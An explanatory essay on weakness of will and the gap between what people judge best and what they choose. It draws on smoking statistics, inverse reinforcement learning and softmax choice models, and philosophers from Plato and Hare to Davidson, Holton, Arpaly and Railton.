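# The gap between what people think they should choose and what they choose, and how models can represent it

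## Judgement, intention and choice

The judgement–choice gap is the difference between the option a person thinks they should take and the one they take. It is common. For example, people stay up late before an early start, or keep a gym membership they meant to cancel. Philosophers have argued since Plato about how the gap is possible, and psychologists have tried to measure it. It also matters to economists and computer scientists who infer people's values from their behaviour, because they will be misled about what a person values if they mistake a lapse for a considered choice.

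Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regards their own smoking as regrettable. There are a great many such people. Of the 28.8 million American adults who smoked in 2022, 67.7% wanted to stop, according to VanFrank, Malarcher and colleagues (2024), in *Adult Smoking Cessation*. Regret is about as common. When Nayak, Pechacek and colleagues (2017), in *Regretting Ever Starting to Smoke*, analysed a 2014 survey that asked 1,331 American smokers whether they would start again if they had it to do over, 71.5% answered no and only about 8% answered yes. (The rest did not know. Earlier surveys in several countries had found regret in 79% to 92% of smokers.)

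### From the best verdict to the cigarette

"What the smoker thinks she should do" is ambiguous. It might refer to her better judgement, which is her overall verdict, given everything she has considered, on which option is best. *Weakness of Will* (2008), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that a better judgement is only a judgement about which option is better, and that it can be mistaken. In the entry's example, a diner named Jimmy picks chocolate mousse over a bowl of dry cereal while judging the cereal healthier. His choice matches his better judgement, because he thinks the mousse is the better dessert once he has considered health and everything else. Likewise, a smoker who knows the risks and sincerely thinks the pleasure is worth them is acting on her better judgement, even if her doctor disagrees.

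Her idealised judgement is the verdict she would reach under improved conditions, such as full information and clear thinking, though which conditions count as improvements is disputed. Her intention is what she has settled on doing, such as smoking her last cigarette on Sunday night. Her choice is what she does on Monday morning with a packet on the table. She can go astray at any of the three steps from the idealised judgement to the choice.

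Ignorance alone can make a person's actual judgement differ from their idealised one. Yong, Karmakar and colleagues (2023), in *Individual and Conjoint Factors Associated With Beliefs About the Harmfulness of Nicotine*, analysed answers from 8,642 smokers in Australia, Canada, England and the United States on how harmful nicotine patches, gum and similar products are compared with cigarettes. The share who gave the correct answer, "much less harmful", ranged from 21.7% in the United States to 29.7% in Australia. Roughly another third thought the products somewhat less harmful, which is partly right. But a smoker who believes that patches are as bad as cigarettes may reasonably judge that there is no point in switching. If she goes on smoking, her choice agrees with her judgement, but that judgement rests on a belief she would drop if she knew the facts.

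A smoker can also judge it best to stop but never decide to stop. The philosopher Richard Holton emphasises this difference between judging and intending. Most philosophers use "weakness of will", or "akrasia", for free and intentional action against one's better judgement, though some deny that such action ever happens. Holton, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, instead uses "weakness of will" for giving up a resolution too easily. In the survey that Nayak and colleagues used, 71.5% of respondents regretted starting and 61.8% had made no attempt to quit in the past year, so at least a third were in both groups. This overlap is only suggestive evidence that many smokers judge it best to quit without deciding to, because a man of seventy can regret having started and still think that quitting at his age is not worth the misery.

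Intention and choice can also differ, as when a smoker throws out the ashtrays and then smokes anyway. In the 2022 figures from VanFrank and colleagues, 53.3% had tried to quit within the past year, while 8.8% had recently succeeded, meaning they quit during the year and stayed off cigarettes for at least six months. The two percentages have slightly different base populations, so one can't be subtracted from the other, and some people who had recently quit had not yet had six months to succeed. But these details are too small to explain the drop. An attempt to quit is decent evidence of an intention to quit, and most of these intentions did not last.

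A person who misjudges what is best and then fails to act on that judgement may still choose well. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly describes Emily, who has always thought it best to finish a doctorate in chemistry and discounts her growing restlessness each time she reconsiders. But the subject does not suit her. If Emily quits on impulse, she acts against her better judgement but quite possibly in line with her idealised one.

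### What opens the gap

Several different causes can produce the same puzzling behaviour:

- False belief. In an example from Evans and colleagues, a diner sets off for a noodle shop without knowing that it is closed, and ends up eating at a vegetarian café.
- Limited thought or ability. A shopper buys the cheaper of two printers and never works out what the ink will cost.
- Temptation. Alice, another of the diners in Evans and colleagues, heads for the vegetarian café by the shortest route, which takes her past a doughnut shop, and she goes in.
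- Social pressure. An employee thinks that someone ought to report a bullying manager, sees that nobody else is going to, and keeps quiet.
- Random error. A commuter who wants the third floor presses the button for the fourth.
- A professed judgement that is not sincere. A smoker tells the doctor "I really ought to stop", meaning only that doctors think so.

The fourth of these covers more than intimidation. Kennedy (2022), in *Metacognitive Agents for Ethical Decision Support*, describes a "value-action gap" between people's ethical values and their actions, and attributes it partly to social and structural obstacles. Kennedy's examples include people who agree that flying is bad for the environment but often take short flights because of cost or convenience, and organisations that promise to respect every employee but fail to act on harassment. Some of the flyers may have weighed the cost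 of the train and judged the flight better overall, in which case they resemble Jimmy and his mousse.

The causes of the gap act at different stages. The diner with the closed noodle shop does what she judges best, but her judgement rests on a mistake about opening hours. Temptation typically acts after the judgement is made, though it can also change the judgement itself, for example by making one more cigarette seem reasonable. A slip of the finger affects only the final action. The insincere smoker may have no gap at all, since she thinks smoking is worth it and she smokes. An observer would see a gap only by taking her remark to the doctor at face value.

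The causes also overlap. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) traces forgetfulness, limited planning and some false beliefs all to limited cognitive capacity. The shopper with the printer could go under either of the first two headings.

### Stated and revealed preference

An observer cannot see a person's better judgement directly, only what the person says and does. A stated preference is inferred from what someone says, and a revealed preference from what they choose. A smoker who says she wants to quit but smokes twenty cigarettes a day has a stated preference for quitting and a revealed preference for smoking.

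Economists have relied heavily on revealed preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains the appeal. If people choose whatever best satisfies their preferences, then their choices show what they prefer, and a single number for each outcome can represent how much they prefer it. Mathematical theorems support the second part by showing that any ordering of preferences that obeys certain axioms of rationality can be represented numerically. But the theorems don't show whether a given person's choices express her preferences, which is the question in the smoker's case. Her words are no safer a guide, since she may be paying lip service. Her choices and her words are both evidence about her better judgement, but either can mislead.

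### Working backwards from behaviour

Researchers who want to infer values from choices divide a person into two parts, a reward function and a planner. The reward function (economists say "utility function") describes numerically what the person values in each situation. The planner turns those values into behaviour. In Armstrong and Mindermann's formulation, it contains all of the person's rationality and all of their biases. The smoker, for example, might have a reward function that ranks being a non-smoker highest and a planner that leads them to smoke whenever a packet is within reach.

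Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a known reward function and searches, by trial and error, for behaviour that earns a lot of reward. This suits chess, where a win can count as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, but it suits scrambling an egg less well, since nobody knows how to write down the reward function. The inverse method takes a candidate reward function, computes how someone with those values would act given an assumed planner, and compares the result with what the person did. It favours the candidates that make the observed behaviour probable.

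The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps (*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Its developers used 110 million recorded trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16% to 24%.

A model that only copies what people do is of little help once circumstances change. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, so the historical record contains few clues about how Danes would behave under a low tax. Rawat and Rust describe a study that first estimated what Danish drivers value and then computed their behaviour under other tax rates. It found that a lower tax on new cars, combined with a higher tax on petrol, could leave most citizens better off. This conclusion assumes that the inferred values are the drivers' real values.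 If the drivers' choices were systematically mistaken, the claim about their welfare might be wrong even if the forecast of their behaviour was right.

### The softmax rule

Every such inference needs a planner. Assuming a perfect one will not do, because a single slip would then be impossible under the person's true values, and the method would have to discard those values. The usual remedy is softmax choice, also called Boltzmann rationality, in which people choose better options more often but not always:

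P(a) ∝ exp(α × value of a)

Here P(a) is the probability of choosing option a, and α (often written β) measures how reliably the person picks what they value more. With two options, the probability of choosing the better one is 1 / (1 + exp(−α × d)), where d is the difference in value. If d is 1, the person chooses the better option 73% of the time at α = 1 and 95% of the time at α = 3. At α = 0 they choose at random, and as α increases the probability of choosing the better option approaches 100%. Errors are also more likely when the difference in value is small. At α = 3, reducing the difference from 1 to 0.1 lowers the probability of choosing the better option from 95% to about 57%, which seems right for two options that are almost equally good.

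*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives a principled argument for the softmax rule. Many patterns of choice could leave a person short of the best available reward by the same average amount. The paper shows that, of these, the softmax rule has the maximum entropy, meaning that it is the most spread-out pattern and adds no further assumption about how the person chooses.

Economists reach the same formula from a different starting point. In the models that Rawat and Rust survey, the person always picks the best option, but the observer sees only some of the person's considerations and treats the rest as random shocks to each option's value. If the shocks follow a certain distribution, the choice probabilities are softmax. So if a commuter takes the slower road 27% of the time, the formula fits equally well whether she errs on those days or has a parcel to drop off.

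Neither reading allows for errors that consistently go in the same direction. The rule is still standard, including in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where developers train language models on people's comparisons between pairs of answers. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, observe that developers typically hold the reliability parameter fixed, which amounts to assuming that departures from what people value are uniform random noise.

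Suppose the smoker has twenty occasions a day on which she could smoke or abstain, and she smokes on nineteen. With α = 3, the rule fits her choices best if smoking is about 1 unit more valuable to her than abstaining. With α = 1, the best fit is about 3 units. No positive α makes abstaining the more valuable option, because under softmax the worse of two options is never chosen more than half the time on average. If she in fact values abstaining more, by 1 unit, then at α = 1 the rule gives her a 27% chance of smoking on each occasion, and the chance of nineteen or more cigarettes out of twenty is roughly one in five billion. A model built on the rule would therefore almost rule out the truth after one day of observations. More days would make the mistake worse, since random errors average out over time and a steady temptation does not. Yet the same model predicts nineteen cigarettes tomorrow,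 which is probably about right. Evans and colleagues conclude from this case that a model can predict the smoker well and still fail to identify what she values.

Computer experiments show the same kind of failure with other biases. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) tested whether fitting α to the data could make up for it, using simulated people with various biases. Fitting α helped somewhat, but a softmax model could not always capture systematically biased behaviour, whatever the value of α. This mismatch between the choice process a model assumes and the one that produced the data is called misspecification. In the simulations of *Human irrationality* (2021), wrongly assuming softmax choice harmed the inferences far more than the type of irrationality did when the observer knew that type. One simulated person in that work plans only a few steps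 ahead and walks to a nearby reward, without considering another reward beyond that range. An observer who assumes softmax choice infers that the nearby reward must be worth nearly as much as the distant one, or more.

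## Whether people can act against their own judgement

In Plato's dialogue *Protagoras*, Socrates denies that anyone acts against their better judgement. He claims that a person who knows, or merely believes, that they could do something better will not carry on with what they are doing. If he is right, a smoker who lights a cigarette must think at that moment that smoking is the best thing she can do, even if she tells her doctor otherwise. A model that infers from her smoking nineteen cigarettes that she ranks smoking above abstaining would then be right about her judgement.

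Two cases in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy make it sound less strange to deny that people can act against their own judgement. Julie books a week in Paris, knowing that a week in Peoria would be cheaper. This doesn't seem odd, since price is only one consideration. Joseph says he is convinced that one option is better all things considered, but freely takes the other. Most people start to wonder whether he means what he says. Judgements about what is best overall seem to be connected to action in a way that judgements about price are not.

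Aristotle, by contrast, held that passion can lead people to voluntarily do what they know is bad, according to Tappolet's survey, also called *Weakness of Will*. Philosophers now mostly ask about acting against a judgement, which, unlike knowledge, can be false.

### Hare's argument

The British moral philosopher R. M. Hare defended a version of Socrates' view in *The Language of Morals* (1952). Applied to the smoker, his argument goes like this:

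1. The function of "ought" judgements is to guide conduct.
2. A judgement guides conduct only if it entails an answer to the question "What shall I do?"
3. No statement of fact answers that question. Only a command to oneself does, such as "Let me put the packet away."
4. So "I ought to put the packet away" entails "Let me put the packet away", and anyone who assents to the first must assent to the second.
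5. Sincere assent to a statement means believing it. Sincere assent to a command to oneself means carrying it out, if the time is now and one has the physical and psychological power to do so.
6. So a smoker who could put the packet away now, and doesn't, does not really judge that she ought to.

Hare had two ways of explaining away apparent counterexamples. Sometimes, he thought, the person is unable to do what they think they should. His example is Medea, the sorceress of Greek myth, whose emotions leave her helpless. In other cases the person uses "ought" in inverted commas, to report other people's standards. The smoker who insincerely told her doctor that she ought to stop used the word this way.

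J. L. Austin, another Oxford philosopher, gave a well-known reply. He imagines a college dinner where dessert is an ice-cream bombe with one segment for each diner. Austin is tempted to take two segments, and does. But he doesn't lose control, or snatch at the ice cream and wolf it down. He writes that "we often succumb to temptation with calm and even with finesse."

Austin's example is good evidence against the idea that everyone who gives in is helpless. It is weaker against Hare's suggestion that the person is only echoing other people's opinions about what he ought to do, since Austin says only that he is "conceivably" going against his principles. Hare could answer that a man who calmly helps himself to a second segment doesn't much believe in the rule of one each. A single case in which the person is both sincere and able to resist would refute Hare, and such cases do seem common.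 For example, a teacher who stays on the sofa when she thinks it is time to start marking is able to get up, and she need not be echoing anyone else's opinion.

If so, one of Hare's steps is wrong, most likely the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Weakness of Will* point out that Hare sometimes uses weaker words than "entail", although his conclusion follows only if he means "entail". A thing can have a function without always performing it. For example, a smoke alarm is meant to warn people of fires, and it is still a smoke alarm when its battery is flat. Similarly, "ought" judgements might exist to guide conduct but sometimes fail to.

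Hare thought the alternative to his view was worse. He argued that if "ought" judgements had no special connection with action, thinking an action best and not doing it would be no odder than thinking one stone the roundest around and picking up another. The philosopher Michael Bratman adds that working out what is best would then be no more closely related to deciding what to do than working out what is chic. Both consequences are hard to accept, but they are reasons only against denying the connection altogether. Many later accounts propose a real connection that still allows people to act against their judgement.

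Hare holds that if someone freely chooses to do something, it follows that she thinks she should do it. If he is right, revealed preference is the right method for finding out what people think they should do, provided the observer knows which choices are free. On Hare's view, a heavy smoker either thinks she should smoke or cannot stop, and she may buy the same number of packets either way.

### Davidson's two kinds of judgement

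The American philosopher Donald Davidson wanted to keep a connection between judgement and action while allowing that people act against their better judgement. In a paper of 1970 he called such action "incontinent", an older word for akratic. A person who does b acts incontinently if and only if:

- she does b intentionally;
- she believes that she could do a instead; and
- she judges a better than b, all things considered.

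The word "intentionally" excludes accidents. A parent who thinks it best to leave the light off while checking on a sleeping baby, but sneezes and knocks the switch on, has not acted incontinently.

Davidson thought it "absolutely certain" that people do act incontinently, though he did not think anyone could prove it. But he also found two principles attractive that seem to rule it out:

P1. If someone wants to do a more than b, and believes she is free to do either, then she does a if she intentionally does one of them.

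P2. If someone judges a better than b, she wants to do a more than b.

Suppose the smoker judges abstaining better than smoking. By P2, she wants to abstain more than she wants to smoke. By P1, if she thinks she is free to do either and intentionally does one of them, she abstains. So she can never intentionally smoke while judging that abstaining is better and thinking she is free to do either.

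Davidson escapes the contradiction by distinguishing conditional from unconditional judgements. A conditional judgement relates an option to some reasons, as in "In light of the price, Peoria is better than Paris." Julie can accept this, and also accept that Paris is better in light of the food, without contradicting herself. Neither judgement implies that one holiday is simply better. Davidson thinks a judgement of this kind stays conditional however many reasons go into it. "In light of everything I have considered, abstaining is better" is still conditional, and a person has to take a further step to reach the unconditional judgement "Abstaining is better." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to the detective Hercule Poirot's position when he sees that his evidence as a whole points to Colonel Mustard, since he might still not conclude that Mustard is guilty.

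P2 is about unconditional judgements, but incontinence is defined as acting against a conditional one. So the smoker violates neither principle if she judges that everything she has considered favours abstaining, but smokes without reaching the unconditional judgement that abstaining is better. Davidson still thinks she is irrational, because she breaks what he calls the principle of continence, that people should do what they judge best on the basis of all the relevant reasons available to them. The pleasure gives her a reason to smoke, but in her own judgement she has no reason to smoke rather than abstain.

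Bratman objects to Davidson's view with the story of Sam, who is depressed and deep into a bottle of wine, although he has to be up early with a clear head. A friend asks how he can think it best to drink. Sam replies, "I think it would be best to abstain. Still, I'm drinking." This sounds like an unconditional judgement, but Davidson has to say that Sam has not really made one, just as Hare would have to say that Sam is insincere or helpless. Yet nothing in the story suggests that Sam is holding back his conclusion.

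Most later philosophers think that Davidson did not show how weakness of will is possible, largely because of cases like this one. If Sam's description of himself is accurate and he drinks freely, then P1 or P2 is false. Alfred Mele holds that how strongly a person wants something can fail to match how highly they rate it. For example, a reward close at hand can attract someone more than they think it is worth, an effect that some psychologists and economists model as hyperbolic discounting. Mele's view amounts to rejecting P2, if wanting something more means having a stronger motive to do it.

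On Davidson's account, a free and intentional choice still shows that the person has not judged the alternative unconditionally better. Tenenbaum's *Akrasia and Irrationality* reads Davidson as holding that even an incontinent person judges her chosen option unconditionally better, so her choice would reveal that judgement too. Davidson uses "better judgement" for something different, the person's verdict in light of all her reasons. An observer could infer that verdict from her choice only by assuming that she obeys the principle of continence, and that assumption is in doubt when a smoker says she wants to quit.

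### Valuing and desiring

If Sam is sincere, something other than his verdict moves him to drink. In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) explains how this can happen by separating valuing from desiring. "What I most want" can mean what I desire most strongly or what I value most. Watson describes a squash player who, while suffering a humiliating defeat, has an urge to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. The player places no value at all on hurting his opponent. More often, people value what they desire, but desire it more strongly than they value it. The smoker is probably like this, since she may well see some value in the pleasure of a cigarette.

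Watson describes two systems in each person. The valuational system consists of the considerations that, together with the person's factual beliefs, produce judgements about what to do, all things considered. The motivational system consists of the considerations that move the person to act. The two must overlap a good deal, because if someone were never inclined to act on a supposed value, that would be evidence that they didn't hold it. But they don't have to match completely. Watson thinks that people act freely to the extent that they can turn their values into action, and that kleptomaniacs seem unfree because their desire to steal operates independently of their values.

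Watson concedes that it is hard to tell from behaviour what people value and what they merely desire, because they are disposed to pursue both. An observer also can't identify people's values by subtracting their appetites. People value a good dinner partly because they get hungry, and most would think themselves worse off if they permanently lost their appetite.

What people say and feel can also mislead us about their values. Someone who was raised to believe that divorce is wicked may feel guilty about leaving a marriage even though she sees no justification for staying in it, and someone with a craving may make a judgement that lasts only as long as the craving does. Watson therefore suggests that people's values are the principles and ends they would say, in a "cool and non-self-deceptive moment", make up a good and defensible life. He admits that the idea that most people have a worked-out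 conception of such a life is something of a fiction.

In 1971, Harry Frankfurt made a different distinction, between people's desires and their desires about those desires. He uses "second-order volition" for wanting a particular desire to lead to action. In his best-known example, an unwilling addict craves a drug but doesn't want to act on the craving. Lecture notes from Pomona College summarise the case by saying that when he takes the drug, his will is not the will he wants to have. Frankfurt contrasts him with a "wanton", who has no second-order volitions and doesn't care which of his desires he acts on.

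Watson objects that a second-order volition is just another desire, so adding it to the conflict doesn't explain why the addict should side with it. Frankfurt replies that a person can end the series of higher-order desires by committing decisively to one of them, but Watson finds this arbitrary. Watson thinks that people usually start by asking which course of action is most worth pursuing. If the addict concludes that he should stop, he will therefore want his desire to stop to prevail.

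The objection seems right. A man raised to be ashamed of resting might want never to act on his desire to rest, yet see on reflection that there is nothing wrong with resting. His second-order volition would then be a poor guide to what he values.

On both accounts, a choice shows which desire the person acted on. The unwilling addict and the wanton might buy the same drug on the same days but differ in their attitudes to buying it. An observer has to find out about those attitudes in some other way, for instance by asking.

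This leaves open whether people act freely when they go against their values. In a later paper, which Tappolet describes, Watson argued that they do not. He considers why Sam would drink the wine if he could have resisted it. If Sam chose not to resist, or thought the effort not worth making, then he changed his mind about what was best. If he underestimated the effort he needed, that is a different fault from weakness. Watson concludes that Sam was unable to resist, but counts him as weak rather than compulsive because normal self-control would have been enough, and Sam could and should have developed it. In effect, Watson extends Hare's appeal to inability to every case of weakness, including the calm ones. But he takes Sam's judgement to be sincere, so an observer who inferred it from his drinking would get it wrong.

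Watson's argument assumes that people fail to resist either because of what they judge or because they are unable to resist. Julia Haas, in a contribution to the Brains Blog's *Empirically-Informed Approaches to Weakness of Will*, describes a mechanism that might be a third explanation. She draws on research suggesting that the mind has several partly independent decision systems, including a deliberative one that compares outcomes and a habitual one that repeats what has worked before. Control goes to the system likely to be most accurate in the situation, even if another system predicts a higher value.

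Haas applies this to Davidson's example of a man who is lying in bed when he realises that he has forgotten to brush his teeth. He judges it better, all things considered, to stay in bed and get a good night's sleep, but he gets up and brushes them. On Haas's account, habit has taken control in a familiar setting, although his deliberation favoured staying in bed. If judgements come from the deliberative system, as Haas assumes, a person could judge one thing best and do another without contradiction. The account leaves open whether an action that habit selects is free in Watson's sense.

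### Giving up a resolution

Holton argued in 1999 that philosophers had misidentified weakness of will, a term he reserves for unreasonably giving up a resolution. He defines a resolution as an intention that someone forms in order to withstand temptations they expect to feel. Suppose a woman resolves on Monday to run five miles on Tuesday, because she knows she will feel lazy. She is weak-willed if she drops the plan out of laziness, but not if she doesn't run because she has broken her leg. Dropping the plan out of laziness is weak-willed whether or not she still thinks on Tuesday that running would be best. Akrasia, by contrast, requires acting against one's judgement at the time.

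This makes Socrates' puzzle much less pressing. In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* (2003), Holton remarks that it is all too easy to see how a later desire could overcome an earlier resolution, so the question is how people ever stick to one.

Holton also claimed that this is what ordinary people mean by "weakness of will". Mele tested the claim by surveying university students, and *What in the world is weakness of will?* (May and Holton, 2010) discusses his results. When Mele asked students to define the phrase, about 15% mentioned doing something one believes or knows one should not do. Only one student (1.4%) mentioned going against a decision or intention. When he offered definitions to choose from, 49% picked acting against a belief about what one should do, 33% picked acting against a decision, and 18% thought the two equally accurate or inaccurate.

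Mele then told students about Joe, who judges on New Year's Eve that it would be best to quit smoking that night but never decides to quit. Joe breaks no resolution, so on Holton's account he should not count as weak-willed. Yet 80% of the students agreed that he displays some weakness of will.

Joshua May and Holton find several faults with these studies. People are much better at applying a concept to cases than at defining it, just as they can recognise a grammatical sentence without being able to state the rule. Joe also says that he will have to psych himself up to make the decision, so some readers may have thought that he had resolved to decide and then failed to. And people who agree that someone shows "some" weakness are claiming very little. When Mele reversed the statement to deny any weakness, only 58% disagreed, but close to 80% would have if the answers had been stable.

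May and Holton ran their own experiments. In the first, 97 people each read one of four stories:

- Newman eats doughnuts two weeks into a diet, against both his judgement and his resolution.
- Christabel thinks it wrong and unwise to have an affair, but plans one and goes through with it.
- Rocky judges it best not to play in a football game, decides to play anyway, and then loses his nerve.
- Kima thinks it best to seduce a colleague, and does so.

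Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the character displayed weakness of will. In a second experiment, 274 students read more uniform stories about Carl, who has always wanted to go skydiving but thinks, on his doctor's advice, that he had better not. The average ratings were:

| What the character acts against | Four different characters | Carl |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement and resolution | 5.57 | 4.01 |
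| Judgement only | 4.29 | 3.00 |
| Resolution only | 4.19 | 3.54 |
| Neither | 3.08 | 2.00 |

Each kind of conflict raised the ratings in both experiments, which is evidence against Holton's original claim, as he and May acknowledge. Characters with only one conflict scored near or below the midpoint of 4, which is evidence against the view they attribute to Mele, that either conflict is enough by itself. May and Holton conclude that weakness of will is a cluster concept, with typical features that each count towards it but no strict definition.

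The pattern is more convincing than the absolute numbers. Carl scored only 4.01 even when he jumped against both his judgement and his resolution, perhaps because jumping out of a plane looks brave. In a third experiment, 117 students judged a man who gave up an evening's reading to go out with friends. He seemed somewhat more weak-willed to them if the friends were likely to pick fights than if they were likely to watch a film. That effect only just reached statistical significance, but Doucet and Turri (2014), in *Non-psychological weakness of will*, likewise found that people are more likely to see an action as weak-willed when its consequences are bad. People seem to call an action weak-willed partly to criticise it, so their use of the term is an uncertain guide to what went on in the person's head.

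These surveys concern the meaning of a phrase, so they can't show whether people act against their better judgement or whether it is irrational to give up a resolution. Tenenbaum doubts that breaking a resolution is irrational in itself. He imagines a man with anorexic tendencies who resolves to eat no more desserts, then decides over dinner that he should enjoy himself and stop worrying about the scales. The man seems sensible. Holton can agree, since he counts only unreasonable revisions as weak-willed, but he then has to explain what makes a revision unreasonable. Tenenbaum thinks the obvious candidate is a judgement that one should not be reconsidering, which leads back to the traditional account.

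Holton's account still matters to an observer because it covers people who abandon their judgement along with their resolution. A smoker who resolves on Sunday night to quit, then decides on Monday morning that one more cigarette would be fine, may choose exactly in line with her Monday judgement. Her choice is then good evidence of what she thinks on Monday but poor evidence of what she thought on Sunday. The philosopher Alison McIntyre argues that a person who gives in while admitting that it is a mistake is typically more rational than one who persuades herself that it is fine. If so, closing the gap between judgement and choice is not always an improvement.

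### A lapse or a change of mind

One could use this to defend Socrates by arguing that perhaps everyone who seems to act against their better judgement has briefly changed it. Tenenbaum asks why a person's words should be better evidence of her judgement than her behaviour. She might decide at the bar that another drink is best, and regret it in the morning. When she later says that she acted against her judgement, she would be reporting what she thought before and after, not at the time.

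Tenenbaum answers with the case of a divorce lawyer who knows a salacious story about a famous client. The lawyer has excellent reasons to keep quiet, understands them, and has resisted the temptation many times. At a party where everyone is gossiping, he tells the story and immediately judges that he has done something tremendously stupid. If he had changed his mind, he would have dropped a stable, well-founded judgement for reasons he could easily see were bad, and returned to it a moment later, with no new information either time. That would be at least as irrational as acting against his judgement. The simpler explanation is that he thought all along that he should keep quiet.

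This is a good argument about the lawyer, but it is weaker for the smoker. A craving could change a person's judgement for a few minutes without giving her any new reason. Neil Levy, another contributor to the Brains Blog discussion, defends an account of this kind, modelled on the disruption of the brain's dopamine system in addiction. Someone who smokes nineteen times a day might do so against a steady judgement, change her mind nineteen times, or do some of each, and we can't tell which from the number of cigarettes. Her opinion of each cigarette as she lights it would be better evidence, if she could give it honestly.

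### Huckleberry Finn

A person's better judgement can also be wrong. In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck is helping his friend Jim escape from slavery. But he has grown up among people who regard Jim as his owner's rightful property, and he believes he ought to turn Jim in. When he gets the chance, he protects Jim instead. Jonathan Bennett brought the case into the philosophical debate in 1974. On the usual reading, Huck acts against his better judgement, and it is good that he does.

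Nomy Arpaly argues that acting against one's judgement can also be more rational than following it. People can judge badly what is best, by overlooking reasons or giving them too little weight. Huck based his judgement mainly on the owner's property rights and ignored his own affection for Jim and much else. When he protects Jim, he acts against one belief but in line with many of his other beliefs and desires. "An agent's best judgment is just another belief," Arpaly writes, and she thinks a theory of rationality should not treat it as special. She also argues that Emily, the restless chemistry student, may be rational to quit even though Emily can't make sense of her own decision.

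The argument credits Huck because he responds to real reasons, even if he doesn't recognise them as reasons. If he had meant to turn Jim in and got lost on the way, the result would have been just as good, but he would deserve no credit. McIntyre, who also discusses Huck, holds that people can be sensitive to more reasons than they can identify.

Defenders of the traditional view reply that Huck makes a mistake in reasoning, whatever the merits of his action, because he concludes that the balance of reasons favours turning Jim in and then does the opposite. They think this is true of anyone who disregards their own conclusion, even if the conclusion is false. Robert Audi takes a middle position. He thinks that acting against one's own judgement counts somewhat against an action's rationality, but that the action can still be rational on balance.

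Both sides can be right about Huck. His action conflicts with his judgement, which is a failure of coherence. But he could restore coherence either by turning Jim in or by giving up the belief that he should, so coherence alone doesn't settle which to change. Most of what he knows about Jim favours giving up the belief.

The traditional side has a good practical reason for following one's better judgement as a general policy. While deciding, people often can't tell whether an impulse is more like Huck's sympathy or a craving, and anyone who regularly preferred impulses to considered judgements would do badly. But this doesn't show that Huck's judgement had any authority in this case.

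Tenenbaum doubts that the case is possible as described. Huck's musings suggest that he thinks he should turn Jim in, while his behaviour suggests that he doesn't, and it isn't clear which should decide the matter. If he protects Jim for good reasons, perhaps he never judged, all things considered, that he should do otherwise, and was only repeating what he had learned from the adults around him. Hare would say that he was using "ought" in inverted commas. His choice would then reveal the judgement that his words misrepresented.

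On Arpaly's reading, Huck's choice is better evidence of what he cares about than his better judgement is, although it does not reveal that judgement. An observer who treated every departure from a better judgement as a mistake would conclude that Huck really wanted to turn Jim in and failed to by mistake. Philosophers could avoid this conclusion if they hold that what is good for someone depends on what a fully informed version of that person would advise, since a better-informed Huck would presumably want Jim to escape. The smoker also acts against her considered judgement when she lights a cigarette. To find out whether she is more like Huck or Sam, an observer would need to know what else she believes and wants, and whether her judgement took it into account.

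## Which judgement the "should" refers to

Huck's better judgement was wrong because he had grown up among people who defended slavery. The smoker who thinks nicotine patches are as harmful as cigarettes is making a more ordinary, factual mistake. A friend who knows the facts may say that she should switch to patches, while agreeing that she doesn't think so now. The friend's "should" refers to the smoker's idealised judgement.

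Many philosophers explain what is good for a person in terms of a verdict of this kind. Loeb (1995) traces the approach to the intuitions that a person's good must be linked to what moves her and that her motives improve when she knows the facts. An account based on her actual desires leaves out the value of knowing the facts. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, which would not be good for her because the two are incompatible and the marriage is doomed.

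### Two ideal advisors

The simplest idealisation is what a person would want for herself if she knew everything relevant. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well Being, and Reasonable Desires*, explains why critics found this too simple. For example, an uneducated labourer's fully informed self, having studied mathematics and discovered the joy of proving theorems, might want to spend the evening on a hard problem. That has little bearing on what would make a good evening for the labourer.

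The philosopher Peter Railton proposed a version that avoids the difficulty by making the informed self an advisor. In *Moral Realism* (1986), he says that something is good for a person if a fully informed and rational version of him, thinking about his actual situation, would want him to want it. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and wants milk. *Peter Railton's Naturalistic Reductionism* (2016) explains that Lonnie is dehydrated, so water would make him feel better and milk would make him feel worse, whatever he believes. An informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want water.

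No such advisor exists, but Metapsychology's *Facts, Values, and Norms*, a review of Railton's essays, reports that for Railton, facts about the actual person determine what the advisor would want. In the same way, a sugar cube's structure makes it true that the cube would dissolve in water, even if nobody ever puts it in water.

In *Internal Reasons* (1995), the philosopher Michael Smith applies a similar idea to reasons for action. He holds that a person has reason to do what she would want herself to do, in her actual circumstances, if she were fully rational. A fully rational person has all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones. She also deliberates well, which includes revising her desires to make them more coherent and unified. Smith expects fully rational people to agree about what to do in any given circumstances, which Railton's account doesn't require. Suppose two smokers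 differ in how much they enjoy cigarettes and how much they fear illness. On either account, one might have good reason to quit and the other might not. But Smith would expect the fully rational versions of the two smokers to agree about both cases.

### Whether one advisor could know enough

An advisor comparing a person's possible lives needs to know what each would be like. David Sobel objected in 1994 that nobody could have all the experience this takes. For example, a person's first kiss might differ from one possible life to another. To know what each first kiss would be like, the advisor would have to experience it as someone who had never kissed anyone, which is possible only once.

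Rosati (1995), who calls these accounts "Ideal Advisor" views, raised a related problem about personality. Her example, as Norlin (1995) summarizes it, is someone choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. Normally, only a certain sort of person can fully appreciate each life. An advisor who could appreciate both would have to change to suit each one, and would have no settled personality from which to prefer one life to the other.

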